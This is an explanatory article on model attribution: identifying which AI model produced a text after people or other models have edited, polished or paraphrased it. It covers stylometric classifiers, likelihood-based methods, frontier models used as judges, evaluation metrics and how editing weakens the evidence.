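# Identifying which AI model produced a text or image after people have edited or combined it

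## What it means to name the model behind an edited work

Model attribution is the task of naming the AI model that produced a given text or image, or at least the model's family or the lab that built it. AI detection is the separate task of determining whether an AI produced it at all. Both borrow from stylometry, which identifies authors by measurable writing habits, such as how often they use small words like *of* and *but*. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, treats naming the source model as a distinct forensic problem and expects investigators to meet increasingly complex "chains of human and machine authorship". Researchers mostly test attribution on unedited model output, although several people have often worked on a document before it ends up in a dispute.

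### The life of one briefing

Suppose a consultant is writing a briefing on a proposed bus route. She jots down five points, and model A turns them into a 1,000-word draft, adding an argument about parking that wasn't in her notes. She cuts a paragraph, rewrites the opening and corrects a figure by hand. Then she pastes the result into another company's product, where model B polishes all the prose.

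While only the notes exist, the source is clearly a person. Once model A has written its draft, the answer depends on whether the question is about ideas or words. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) defines a document's ideas as what its author decided to say (claims, events, organisation) and its prose as the words used to say it. Either can come from a person or a model, which gives four combinations. The briefing is mostly human ideas in AI prose, but model A supplied both the ideas and the prose of the parking argument, so even at this stage no single label accurately describes the whole document.

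*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) examined, sentence by sentence, how often models add ideas of their own to scientific peer reviews. When three models were asked to paraphrase a human review, 82–91% of the resulting sentences still expressed a wholly human insight. When the models expanded a few human criticisms into a full review, the kind of task Model A had in the briefing, 69–86% of sentences combined a human point with substance added by the model. GPT-4o, one of the three models, also did the labelling, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between paraphrasing and expanding is too wide to be an artefact of that.

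The organisation of a text is hard to class as either ideas or wording. Desai and colleagues count it among the ideas. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, suggest that where a model has restructured a human draft, the content could be credited to the person and the structure to the AI. Some evidence suggests that structure survives rewording. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Actor*, separate the "creator" of a text, who lays down its logic, from the "editor", who controls its surface, and they counted how often clauses were linked by elaboration, contrast or attribution. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, human texts scored 0.92 against their AI-polished versions and 0.84 against texts generated entirely by a model. The difference is about as large as the spread among individual texts, so it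 shows a tendency but can't be used to decide a single case.

The consultant's hand edits change the wording less than she might think. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people revised a model's drafts to suit their own style, but the results were still closer to the model's writing than to what the same people wrote unaided.

Credit can also be divided by share of words. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of people writing audio descriptions from AI drafts, assumes that each new editor keeps some fraction of the existing text, so the earlier contributors' shares are multiplied by that fraction. Suppose the consultant keeps 70% of model A's draft, and model B then keeps 80% of the consultant's version. Model A's share of the final briefing is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, and model B's is 20%. The consultant's share is only 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%, even though the consultant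 supplied nearly every idea.

After a model paraphrases a text, either the original writer or the model could count as its author. Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, measured how much this choice affects classifiers' scores. They trained classifiers to tell apart seven sources (people and six language models of the time), had ChatGPT paraphrase the texts, and scored the results both ways. After one paraphrase, the best classifier's score fell by 57.1% when the original writer was the correct answer, but by only 6.9% when ChatGPT was. Most of the apparent failure came from the choice of correct answer, since the paraphrased texts now carried ChatGPT's style. Tripto and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on the purpose, with the original writer counting as the author for plagiarism or copyright and the paraphraser for detecting machine style.

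An attribution of the briefing therefore has to give each model's role as well as its name, with model A as the drafter and model B as the polisher. *DETree* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels texts this way, using 1,204 source categories such as "human_polish_Gemini1.5", meaning a human text that Gemini 1.5 polished. The paper also tests chains of three authors by asking a system to separate two sets of texts whose histories differ in one position. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random text of one kind above a random text of the other, where 50% is no better than guessing. AUROC was 98–100% for the last editor, 84–97% for the first author and 68–82% for the middle editor. These results are less encouraging for the briefing than they look, because the first-author tests compared a model with a human, and the instructions given at the middle step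 also differed. The tests did not cover the harder problem of telling whether model A or a rival model wrote the first draft.

### How precise, and from which list

An attribution can name the right lab (Anthropic) and family (Claude Opus) but the wrong version (Claude Opus 5.5). *Every Step Counts* (2025) defines model attribution as identifying the specific model or even its version. *AICD Bench* (2026), which deals with computer code, argues for identifying only the family, because the growing number of deployed models makes it impractical to tell each one apart. A family can be broad, though. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts every GPT model from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single family, so a correct answer in its test identifies OpenAI but not the version.

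AI detection does not require this precision, so good detection results do not carry over to naming a model. Desai and colleagues gave current general-purpose models one text at a time, with no list of candidates. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-generated texts as AI, but this is not evidence that it could name the models behind them. On a separate set of stories, news articles and op-eds, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but accuracy on texts from the other eight labs never passed 35%.

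Most attribution studies give the method a list of candidate sources. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) defines two versions of this task. In closed-set attribution, the true source is always among the candidates. In open-set attribution, it may be missing, and the method has to detect that. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) observes that research mostly assumes the closed set, while practical cases are often open. If an investigator's list includes model A but not model B, a closed-set method applied to the polished briefing must still return a listed name, and that name alone doesn't show that the model behind the final wording was missing from the list. Verification is the narrower task of deciding whether one particular candidate produced the text.

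### Kinds of evidence, kinds of alteration

Four kinds of evidence can support an attribution. A passive fingerprint is a statistical pattern that appears in a model's outputs without anyone adding it, such as frequent use of certain words. In a direct test, an investigator prompts the suspected model, or computes the probability it assigns to the disputed text, and compares the result with those from other models. A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer inserts during or after generation and that a matching detector or key can read. A provenance record is information kept about the output, such as signed metadata, a server log or an edit history.

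In the briefing, these could point to different models. The final wording would carry model B's fingerprint most strongly. Model B's rewording may have weakened any watermark in model A's draft, while a log at the company that runs model A could still hold the draft intact. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) adds that marking a text does not establish what intellectual role the model played, because a watermark from model B would look much the same whether it had come up with the whole rationale for the bus route or only corrected the punctuation. A detailed record can distinguish those cases. The editing tool in *Who Asked for This?* (2026) links each word to the operation and the exact request that introduced it, and labels any change that has no request as unexplained. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) examines a similar record for pictures, region by region, and compares it with the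 creators' own sense of who contributed what.

What happened to a work after generation matters as much as the kind of evidence. The main alterations of text have rough equivalents in images:

| Alteration | In a text | Nearest equivalent in an image |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-editing | An editor fixes spelling, punctuation and single words | Retouching a small flaw |
| Partial rewriting | Someone replaces some sentences and leaves the rest | Inpainting: a model fills in a selected area |
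| Full paraphrase | A person or model rewords every sentence and keeps the meaning | A model redraws the whole picture from the original |
| Splicing | Someone joins passages from different sources | Compositing parts of several pictures |
| AI polish | A model smooths a person's draft | A model enhances a photograph |
| Several models in turn | One model rewords another's output | One model generates, another enlarges or repaints |

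Cropping and recompression don't fit neatly into the table. Cropping removes evidence, much as quoting one paragraph of a text does. Recompression happens whenever software saves an image again in a format like JPEG. It slightly changes pixel values across the whole picture without visibly altering it, so it can damage faint traces even when nobody meant to edit the image.

Each passage of a spliced text still has a single source, but polishing mixes both sources in nearly every sentence and leaves no boundary to find. This is one reason the amount of editing is a poor guide. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) found that the number of surface edits explained little about how AI detectors' scores changed. The type of edit, its direction (towards human or towards machine) and its continuity explained more.

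The amount of AI editing is also hard to define. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) multiplies scope, the proportion of words the AI edit touched, by intensity, how much those words changed on average, to get an overall magnitude. A light polish of 60% of the words at intensity 0.2 yields 0.12, the same as a heavy rewrite of 15% of the words at intensity 0.8, although the second leaves most of the original author's sentences unchanged. Papers also differ in which words they count as AI text. *OpAI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of human documents that a model revises in stages, counts every word of a sentence that a model has rewritten, including words the model left unchanged. If model B alters two words in a twenty-word sentence, the sentence is 100% AI under that rule but 10% AI under a word-by-word comparison.

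Whole-document labels have the same problem. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even in a set where the lightest version changed a median of 2% of the words, whereas the commercial detector Pangram applies the label only past a threshold. Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Content and Expression*, sort texts by content and expression into four types, much like the four combinations of ideas and prose, but concede that the scheme becomes hard to apply when a person and a model take turns. The name of one type, the "humanized" AI draft, can also mislead. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), which uses the same data, points out that a model, a tool or a person may have done the humanizing.

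### Reading the scores

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, means little unless it is compared with the score expected from guessing. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) reports 81% accuracy in choosing among eight models from different families, where guessing would score 12.5%. Accuracy was 61% in choosing between two sizes of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, where guessing would score 50%. The first result is therefore nearly four fifths of the way from chance to a perfect score, while the second is less than a quarter of the way.

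Accuracy also overstates how well a method works when one source dominates. If 90 of 100 texts come from model A and 10 from model B, a method that always answers "model A" is 90% accurate but can't tell the two apart. Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging the F1 scores of all the sources with equal weight. A source's F1 combines precision (how many of the texts assigned to the source really came from it) and recall (how many of the source's texts the method found) as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The always-A method gets 0.95 for model A and 0 for model B, so its macro-F1 is 0.47. Ko and colleagues gave the same prompts to all five of their model families, so their sources are balanced, and the choice of measure affects the scores far less than the test conditions do. Both measures are 99.7% on familiar material. When the subject matter and the model versions are both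 new, accuracy is 74.3% and macro-F1 is 74.0%.

The false positive rate matters most to anyone facing an accusation. It is the share of outputs not from the named source that a method wrongly assigns to it. In AI detection, this is the share of human texts flagged as AI, and the best methods now have very low rates. Of 9,687 human documents in the study by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one and Pangram none, though Pangram's result is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 10,000. In model attribution, false positives also include outputs from other models, so a method that never flags human text as AI may still attribute text to the wrong model.

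Any method can lower its false positive rate by naming a source less often, so a fair comparison fixes that rate, commonly at 1%, and measures the share of true cases each method still catches. Methods with similar AUROC scores can differ widely on this measure. In a four-way test by Li and colleagues, two earlier methods, CoCo and DeTeCtive, had AUROC scores of 97.7% and 95.7%. At a 1% false positive rate, CoCo identified 76% of AI-polished human texts and DeTeCtive identified none.

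None of these rates is yet the probability that model A wrote the text in hand. To get there one needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if model A is the source than if something else is, and the base rate, which is how common model A's texts are among those examined. Bayes' rule in odds form connects them:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

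Suppose a method names model A for 90% of the texts that model A wrote and for 1% of all others. When it names model A, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90. If one text in ten comes from model A, the odds that model A wrote a given text are 1 to 9 beforehand and 90 to 9, or 10 to 1, afterwards, a probability of 91%. If only one text in a hundred comes from model A, the odds afterwards are 90 to 99, a probability of 48%, which is far too low to justify accusing anyone. Among 10,000 such texts, the method correctly names model A for 90 of the 100 texts that model A wrote, but it also wrongly names model A for 99 of the other 9,900.

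The likelihood ratio of 90 holds only for texts like those used to measure it. Suppose polishing by model B halves the detection rate to 45% and raises the false positive rate to 5%, because polished texts from different origins resemble one another. The likelihood ratio then drops to 9. Even if one text in ten comes from model A, a flagged text is then just as likely to have come from another source as from model A.

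## How a model is recognised from text nobody has edited

To measure the rates behind a likelihood ratio, researchers need texts whose source they already know, so they mostly generate the texts themselves and test them unedited. Results on these texts are close to the best that attribution can achieve, and editing usually lowers them. Some methods train a classifier on features of the text, others compare the probabilities that several language models assign to it, and the newest ask a capable general-purpose model who wrote it.

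### Classifiers trained on features of the text

A feature is any measurable property of a text. Many classifiers use n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring items. For example, "based on the" is a word 3-gram and "ased" is a character 4-gram. Replacing each word with its part of speech gives grammatical n-grams, so "a cold wet morning" and "the long dull meeting" both become article–adjective–adjective–noun. Other features count commas, headings or bullet points. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from the whole text. Similar texts get similar lists.

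Very common words would swamp raw counts, so researchers often weight n-grams by TF-IDF. In its basic form, this multiplies a term's frequency in one text by log(N ÷ d), where N is the number of texts in the collection and d is the number that contain the term. A term that appears in every text gets a weight of zero. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, then learns how strongly each feature points to each candidate model. It adds up the evidence into a score s for every candidate and converts the scores into probabilities:

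probability of candidate k = exp(s_k) ÷ [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_K)]

These probabilities always add up to one, whether or not the true source is among the K candidates.

Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind on each group of features separately. They used answers from eight models, all from different families, to 799 open-ended prompts, so guessing would score 12.5%. They put all the answers to a given prompt into either training or testing, so the classifier couldn't succeed by memorising topics. They then repeated the test after cutting words from the start and end of each answer and removing its layout, capitals, punctuation, symbols and emojis.

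| Features | What they record | Accuracy on full answers | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and behaviour | Length, headings, lists, punctuation, repetition | 52.4% | 25.6% |
| Stylometric | Range of vocabulary, function words, part-of-speech n-grams | 60.7% | 49.6% |
| Lexical | Single words, word pairs, short runs of characters | 80.1% | 67.8% |
| Embedding | The text as a whole | 66.0% | 50.9% |
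| All combined | | 81.4% | 67.0% |

Word choice provides most of the information that identifies a model, and adding all the other features improves identification by barely a point. Word choice is also the evidence least affected by the removals, which reduced its margin over guessing by less than a fifth, compared with two thirds for layout.

The embedding does worse than plain word counts because it mostly reflects the subject of the text, which the prompt determines. When Modarres and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of all the models' answers to the same prompt from each answer's embedding, accuracy rose from 66% to 84%. An investigator can rarely do this, since it requires the original prompt and a new answer from every candidate model. Wording patterns seem to persist when the subject changes. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), reviewing earlier work,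 reports that even simple n-gram classifiers can tell models apart in several kinds of text.

Further training can adapt a general-purpose embedding to tell models apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an embedding network, adjusting its internal parameters until it separated texts by source. They trained it on 10,000 answers from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and tested it on another 1,000 from each. The classifier named the right model for 97.1% of the test answers, compared with 20% for guessing. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, accuracy was only 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

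The researchers tested what the classifier had learned by removing information from the text and retraining it on what remained. Without punctuation and markup, accuracy was 95.1%. When they shuffled the words of each answer, which removes grammar, phrasing and argument but keeps the word counts, accuracy was still 88.9%. It fell sharply, to 39.1%, only when they shuffled the letters, because all five models use letters at nearly the same rates. The classifier therefore identifies these models mostly by how often they use particular words. This also explains why a plain logistic regression on single words and word pairs reached 85.5%.

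Ordinary words help identify a model. GPT-4o favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on" and used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less than the others. Layout also helps. When Sun and colleagues replaced all the words with a placeholder and kept only markup such as bold type, headings and lists, accuracy was 73.1%. Using only the first token of an answer (a word or part of a word) gave about 50% accuracy. A user who copies an answer into a report will often delete its opening phrase and lose its markup, so both kinds of evidence may be gone before anyone edits a sentence.

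Ordinary variation in how people use a model reduces accuracy less. In tests on four smaller open models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the prompt asked for one paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when it asked for plain text. Classifiers trained on one of four prompt collections scored 88–99% on the other three. The sampling method, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, had almost no detectable effect on the text. A classifier could tell two methods apart at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

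Naming the model that wrote a text is harder than telling machine text from human text, even on the same material. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which the same 11 teams attempted both tasks. The data were 73,193 texts, consisting of *New York Times* articles and counterparts from six models. For detection, the best F1 score was 1.000 and five teams scored above 0.99. For attribution, the best macro-F1 score was 0.953, only three teams scored above 0.9, the median was 0.570 and the lowest was 0.187. The same five teams led both tasks, but one team that scored 0.988 on detection scored only 0.455 on attribution.

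The organisers' baseline had each candidate model rewrite the text and chose the model that changed it least. It did far worse, with a macro-F1 between 0.05 and 0.09. Always naming the same one of six equally common models would score about 0.05. The winning team combined several fine-tuned language models, but the runner-up reached 0.922 with hand-built style features and TF-IDF. How carefully a team builds its classifier seems to matter at least as much as the type it chooses.

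Rao, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Two Birds with One Stone*, suggest that attributing a text to a particular model is harder than detecting that a model wrote it because models' texts resemble one another more than they resemble human texts. They trained one classifier to separate human essays from ChatGPT's, and another to separate ChatGPT's from those of GPT4All, an open chat model. The first classifier's errors fell quickly in training, while the second's fell slowly and unevenly. They also plotted the features that a single classifier had learned for all the sources. Human texts formed their own cluster, while the models' texts overlapped.

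On a collection of news articles from people and eight models, three of them from OpenAI, classifiers using simple word features (word counts or TF-IDF) averaged an F1 of 46.8%, while fine-tuned language models averaged 71%. Rao and colleagues' system, DA-MTL, uses one shared network to predict both whether a person or an AI wrote a text and which model produced it. Learning the two tasks together raised F1 by about 2% on average.

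### Comparing likelihoods under one language model per source

Training rewards a classifier for using anything that separates its sources, including quirks that the next release will drop. Ko and colleagues designed ATLAS to avoid this. It learns to imitate each source, rather than learning the boundaries between sources, and then checks which imitation best fits the disputed text.

ATLAS starts from Qwen2.5-7B and keeps its weights fixed. For each of five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama), it learns a short prefix that goes before the text and a small correction to the weights, W_k = W + B_k A, where all families share the matrix A and each family k has its own B_k. Together, these additions amount to 0.33% of the model's parameters.

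A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. For a training text of n tokens from family k, ATLAS minimises

loss = −(1 ÷ n) × [log p_k(token 1) + log p_k(token 2) + … + log p_k(token n)]

where p_k is the probability under family k's prefix and correction. Training on a Claude text thus makes that text more probable under the Claude condition. Nothing in the formula rewards telling Claude from GPT, and the label serves only to select which condition to train.

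To attribute a new text, ATLAS computes every token's probability under all five conditions. The obvious next step would be to average the log-probabilities and pick the highest, but then a few tokens with extreme values can decide the result. ATLAS instead compares the conditions token by token and caps each comparison:

score of family k on one token = the product, over every rival family j, of min(p_k ÷ p_j, 1)

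A family scores 1, the maximum, when no rival makes the token more probable. ATLAS also computes versions of the score that lower the penalty for a small ratio, by raising each ratio to the powers ½, ¼ and ⅛. It averages all these scores over the whole text and attributes the text to the family with the highest average.

Suppose a newer GPT version wrote a ten-token passage, and the only candidates are GPT and Claude. Nine tokens are each 1.5 times as probable under the GPT condition. The tenth is a word that the older GPT version in the training data hardly ever used, and it is 100 times as probable under the Claude condition. Plain averaging picks Claude, because the nine tokens together are only 1.5⁹ ≈ 38 times as probable under GPT, which is too little to offset the tenth. With the cap, GPT scores 1 on nine tokens and 0.01 on the tenth, for an average of 0.90. Claude scores 0.67 on nine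 tokens and 1 on the tenth, for an average of 0.70, so ATLAS picks GPT.

Ko and colleagues' measurements fit this account. With 10,000 training texts per family, clipping raised accuracy on new versions from 78.2% to 82.8%, and from 67.0% to 72.1% when the domains were also new. It made almost no difference on the versions used in training.

Those figures come from MAABench, a benchmark that Ko and colleagues built to change one condition at a time. It includes four versions from each model family. Methods are trained on the oldest, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the three later ones are used only in testing. The training texts are news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews. The new domains are patent abstracts and questions for an online forum, and the instruction to the model is also worded differently. Every text is 90–220 words of continuous prose, so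 headings and lists can't reveal the source. Guessing would score 20%. The table compares ATLAS with the two fine-tuned classifiers described above, which Ko and colleagues rebuilt on a network of the same size.

| Method | Familiar conditions | New domains | New versions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 99.7% | 98.0% | 84.3% | 74.3% |
| Classifier of Sun and colleagues | 99.6% | 95.0% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
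| DA-MTL | 99.6% | 95.3% | 71.1% | 65.0% |

The three methods are practically tied under familiar conditions, so testing them only there would not reveal that one does 12 points better when the versions change. New domains barely lower the scores here, but that may depend on how varied the training texts are. On another benchmark, where the methods were trained only on news and tested on essays, DA-MTL fell from 99.9% to 62.2% and Sun and colleagues' classifier from 89.9% to 41.1%, while ATLAS fell only from 99.8% to 95.7%.

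The errors on MAABench are also uneven, and this matters more for an accusation than the average does. When the domain and version were both new, ATLAS assigned 52.5% of Gemini texts and 24.2% of GPT texts to Claude. Those mistakes alone give Claude a false positive rate of at least 19% across the four other families. Even if ATLAS had recognised every Claude text, no more than 57% of its "Claude" answers would have been right, and the likelihood ratio for such an answer would be about 5. Under familiar conditions, the average likelihood ratio for a named family is above 1,000.

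The same changes barely affected AI detection. When both the domain and the model version were new, ATLAS still detected 97% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate, but it attributed one text in four to the wrong model family.

### Asking a frontier model

The third method needs no training data. Desai and colleagues asked frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to name the developer, family and version behind a single text, without a list of candidates, web access or samples for comparison. Before answering, each model had to list its observations, each with a quotation, the source it suggested and the strength of the evidence. The model then weighed these observations, identified the deciding factor and answered with a confidence between 0 and 1.

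The test texts came from 34 models built by 11 labs and released between September 2024 and October 2026. They were short stories, news articles and op-eds, with 25 prompts for each kind. Five models acted as judges:

| Judge | Correct lab, for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Correct lab, for texts from the other eight | Correct lab, all texts | Correct family, all texts | Exact model, all texts |
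|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

The overall score depends heavily on the mix of texts. Fable 5.2's figures imply that about 13 of the 34 models came from the three large labs. If those labs had produced nine in ten of the texts, as they might in a school or an office, the same rates would give an overall score of 93% instead of 60%.

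The near-perfect figures for the large labs are the share of each lab's own texts that the best judges recognise. They don't show how often those judges wrongly attribute other texts to the same labs. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon assigned at least 89% of the texts from two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude, possibly because of distillation. An answer of "Anthropic" is therefore much weaker evidence when Kimi K3 could plausibly have produced the text. The two weakest judges mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic whatever the text, so even their correct answers provide little information.

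Judges can identify the exact model only if it is an older one. Fable 5.2 correctly named the model for 64% of texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. The judges usually named an older model from the same lab instead. Desai and colleagues think this is probably because judges learn a model's style from text in their training data, which contains little from recent models. In a dispute over a current product, this method can at best support a claim about which lab made the model.

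Unlike a classifier, a language model used as a judge gives reasons that a reader can check. The judges in the study by Desai and colleagues largely agreed on how each large lab's models write. They described GPT's texts as hedged and full of aphorisms, with curly quotation marks and no comma before the "and" in a list. Claude's had dry wit, quiet endings and spaces around the dashes, and Gemini's had stacked adjectives, stock clichés and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. Fable 5.2 attributed one story to Gemini 3 Flash with 40% confidence, citing clipped, aphoristic endings, mixed apostrophes and stray spaces, and called the version a best guess. Such cues are easy to verify in the original file, but a word processor that standardises quotation marks would erase some of them. The profiles were compiled only from texts whose lab the judge had named correctly, so they don't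 show how often the same cues mislead.

### Why near-perfect scores do not carry over

A standard test uses texts the classifier has not seen, but they come from the same model versions as the training texts and usually from the same kinds of prompts. A writing pattern that lasts for only one release is therefore as useful to the classifier as a permanent one, and the score does not show which kind the classifier relies on.

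Many habits probably change between releases because developers add them late in development. Sun and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Using layout alone, their classifier identified 77.7% of texts from four finished assistants, but only 38.5% from the same models before post-training. Guessing would score 25%. Developers can also redo post-training without rebuilding the whole model, so a new release can have different formatting and favourite phrases. Consistent with this, Ko and colleagues found that accuracy fell further with each release after the version the classifier was trained on.

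A new version isn't always a problem, though. Opus 5.5 recognised the labs behind GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon even though both came out after it. A frontier model has probably been trained on the output of many versions from each large lab and learned what they share, whereas ATLAS was trained on one version per family. Regular retraining might therefore recover much of the lost accuracy. It needn't take much data, since ATLAS reached 80% on new versions with only 1,000 texts per family. But somebody still has to notice the new release, collect its outputs and retrain before the disputed text turns up.

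Retraining a classifier can't help it identify a model that isn't on its list of candidates. Sun and colleagues left one model at a time out of training, then tested the classifier on that model's texts. When Grok was left out, the classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. When ChatGPT was left out, it assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Because these errors are consistent, checking more texts from the same source would only make the wrong answer look better supported.

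The classifier's probabilities can't be used to reliably detect a text from an unlisted model either, because they have to add up to one over the listed models. ATLAS has a similar limitation. If a text from an unlisted model is a thousand times less probable than usual under every condition, the ratios between the conditions don't change, and neither do the scores. Ko and colleagues leave unlisted families to future work.

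The frontier models used as judges in Desai and colleagues' study often defaulted to a familiar lab, even though they could name any source or express doubt. This sometimes showed in their explanations. For most of the open models' texts that they wrongly attributed to Claude, they cited few of the traits that distinguish Claude's writing.

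## What editing and paraphrase do to the traces in text

Each token in a text contributes a little evidence about which model produced it, and the total evidence is the sum of these contributions. Editing changes some of them, and the effect on the total depends on how much of the original text survives and where the new words came from.

### How evidence thins

Suppose models A and B are the only candidates. The probability a model assigns to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the tokens. The log of the likelihood ratio for A over B is therefore a sum with one term, log(p_A ÷ p_B), for each token. Ko and colleagues built ATLAS on token probabilities like these, but it caps each comparison.

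If A wrote the text, each token adds some amount d to the sum on average, so n tokens add n × d. Now suppose someone edits the text and a share s of the tokens survives. The new tokens, a share of 1 − s, add e each on average, and the total becomes

log-likelihood ratio = n × [s × d + (1 − s) × e]

If a person whose writing habits are no closer to A's than to B's rewrites the text, their words are about equally probable under both models, so e is about zero. If model B rewrites it, the new words are more probable under B, so e is negative.

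In a text of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words) with d = 0.02, a typical token is only 2% more probable under A than under B. If B edits the text, and a typical token that B writes is 2% more probable under B than under A, then e = −0.02.

| What happened to model A's text | Log-likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio for A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 × 0.02 = 8 | about 2,980 |
| A neutral editor replaced half | 400 × 0.01 = 4 | about 55 |
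| A neutral editor replaced three quarters | 400 × 0.005 = 2 | about 7 |
| Model B rewrote half | 400 × (0.01 − 0.01) = 0 | 1 |
| Model B rewrote three quarters | 400 × (0.005 − 0.015) = −4 | about 1 ÷ 55 |

A neutral edit of half the text therefore reduces the ratio to its square root. Deleting half the text has the same effect, because n falls to 200. If B's texts are nine times as common as A's in the setting, the probability that A wrote the original is 99.7% when the text is unedited and 86% when half of it has been neutrally edited. When B has rewritten half, the probability is 10%, the same as before examining the text.

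A ratio of 1 can also occur when a document contains strong evidence of both models. If B rewrote only the second half, the first 200 tokens favour A by 55 to 1 and the last 200 favour B by the same ratio, so they cancel out. Examining the halves separately would reveal both models, but splitting the document this way would not separate them if B had edited every sentence.

The figures are illustrative. The value of d depends on the two models, the subject and the task, and tokens are not independent. Changing one word alters the context of the words after it, so even unedited tokens may contribute slightly more or less evidence than before. The contributions also tend to be correlated. An unusual subject can make dozens of tokens favor the wrong model, so real totals vary more around the average than they would with 400 independent tokens.

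The right value of e for an AI editor is also uncertain. Tripto and colleagues found that ChatGPT's paraphrases carried ChatGPT's style, which suggests that a full paraphrase by B points clearly to B. For AI editing in general, e may be closer to zero. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), one classifier distinguished AI-generated text from human text with 93% accuracy, but AI-edited text from human text with only 70%.

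### When a model rewords the text

Modarres and colleagues measured the effect of paraphrase on the same answers they had used for unedited text. The answers came from eight models in eight families, so guessing would score 12.5%. In one version, GPT-4o mini reworded only about a third of the sentences in each answer. In another, it reworded the whole answer, with instructions to keep every fact, name, number and qualification, the broad order of paragraphs and lists, and roughly the original length. The researchers did not tell it which model had written the answer. They then made further versions by removing the same surface cues as in their test of unedited answers, including the first and last 15 words of nearly every answer.

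| Features | Unedited | A third of sentences paraphrased | Fully paraphrased | Fully paraphrased, surface cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and behaviour | 52.4% | 50.9% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Stylometric | 60.7% | 58.2% | 53.3% | 41.8% |
| Lexical | 80.1% | 74.4% | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| Embedding | 66.0% | 63.7% | 57.8% | 41.9% |
| All combined | 81.4% | 77.9% | 71.9% | 55.9% |

Rewording a third of the sentences lowered accuracy by 3.6 points and rewording all of them lowered it by 9.5, so the loss was roughly proportional to the share of text changed. A full paraphrase leaves hardly any sentence intact. If it were neutral, meaning that the new words carried no information about the original model, the formula would give an accuracy close to 12.5%. The actual accuracy was 71.9%, so much of what identifies a model must survive the paraphrase, probably in the choice and order of points,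 the level of detail, and words that have no good substitute. In the formula, e is therefore positive for a paraphrase this faithful.

Layout features lost only four points under full paraphrase, because GPT-4o mini had instructions to keep the layout. That also explains why combining all the features became more useful after paraphrase. The combination beat word choice alone by about one point on unedited answers and by almost four on fully paraphrased ones. Pasting an answer into a plain document removes this advantage. Cutting 15 words from each end of an otherwise unedited answer and stripping its layout lowered accuracy to 71.9%, the same accuracy as after a model reworded the entire text. A user could cause that drop just by copying the body of an answer without its greeting, headings and closing offer of help.

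With eight equally common models, the classifier's accuracy can be converted into an average likelihood ratio. The share of other models' texts that it wrongly assigns to any one model averages (100% − accuracy) ÷ 7. On unedited answers this is 2.7%, so the likelihood ratio for a named model is 81.4 ÷ 2.7, or about 31. The ratio falls to 25 when a third of the sentences are paraphrased, to 18 after full paraphrase, and to 9 when the surface cues are also removed. If one text in ten came from the named model, a ratio of 31 would mean a 77% probability that it was the source, and a ratio of 9 would mean 50%. A ratio of 9 is still much better than guessing, but an accusation based on it would then be wrong half the time.

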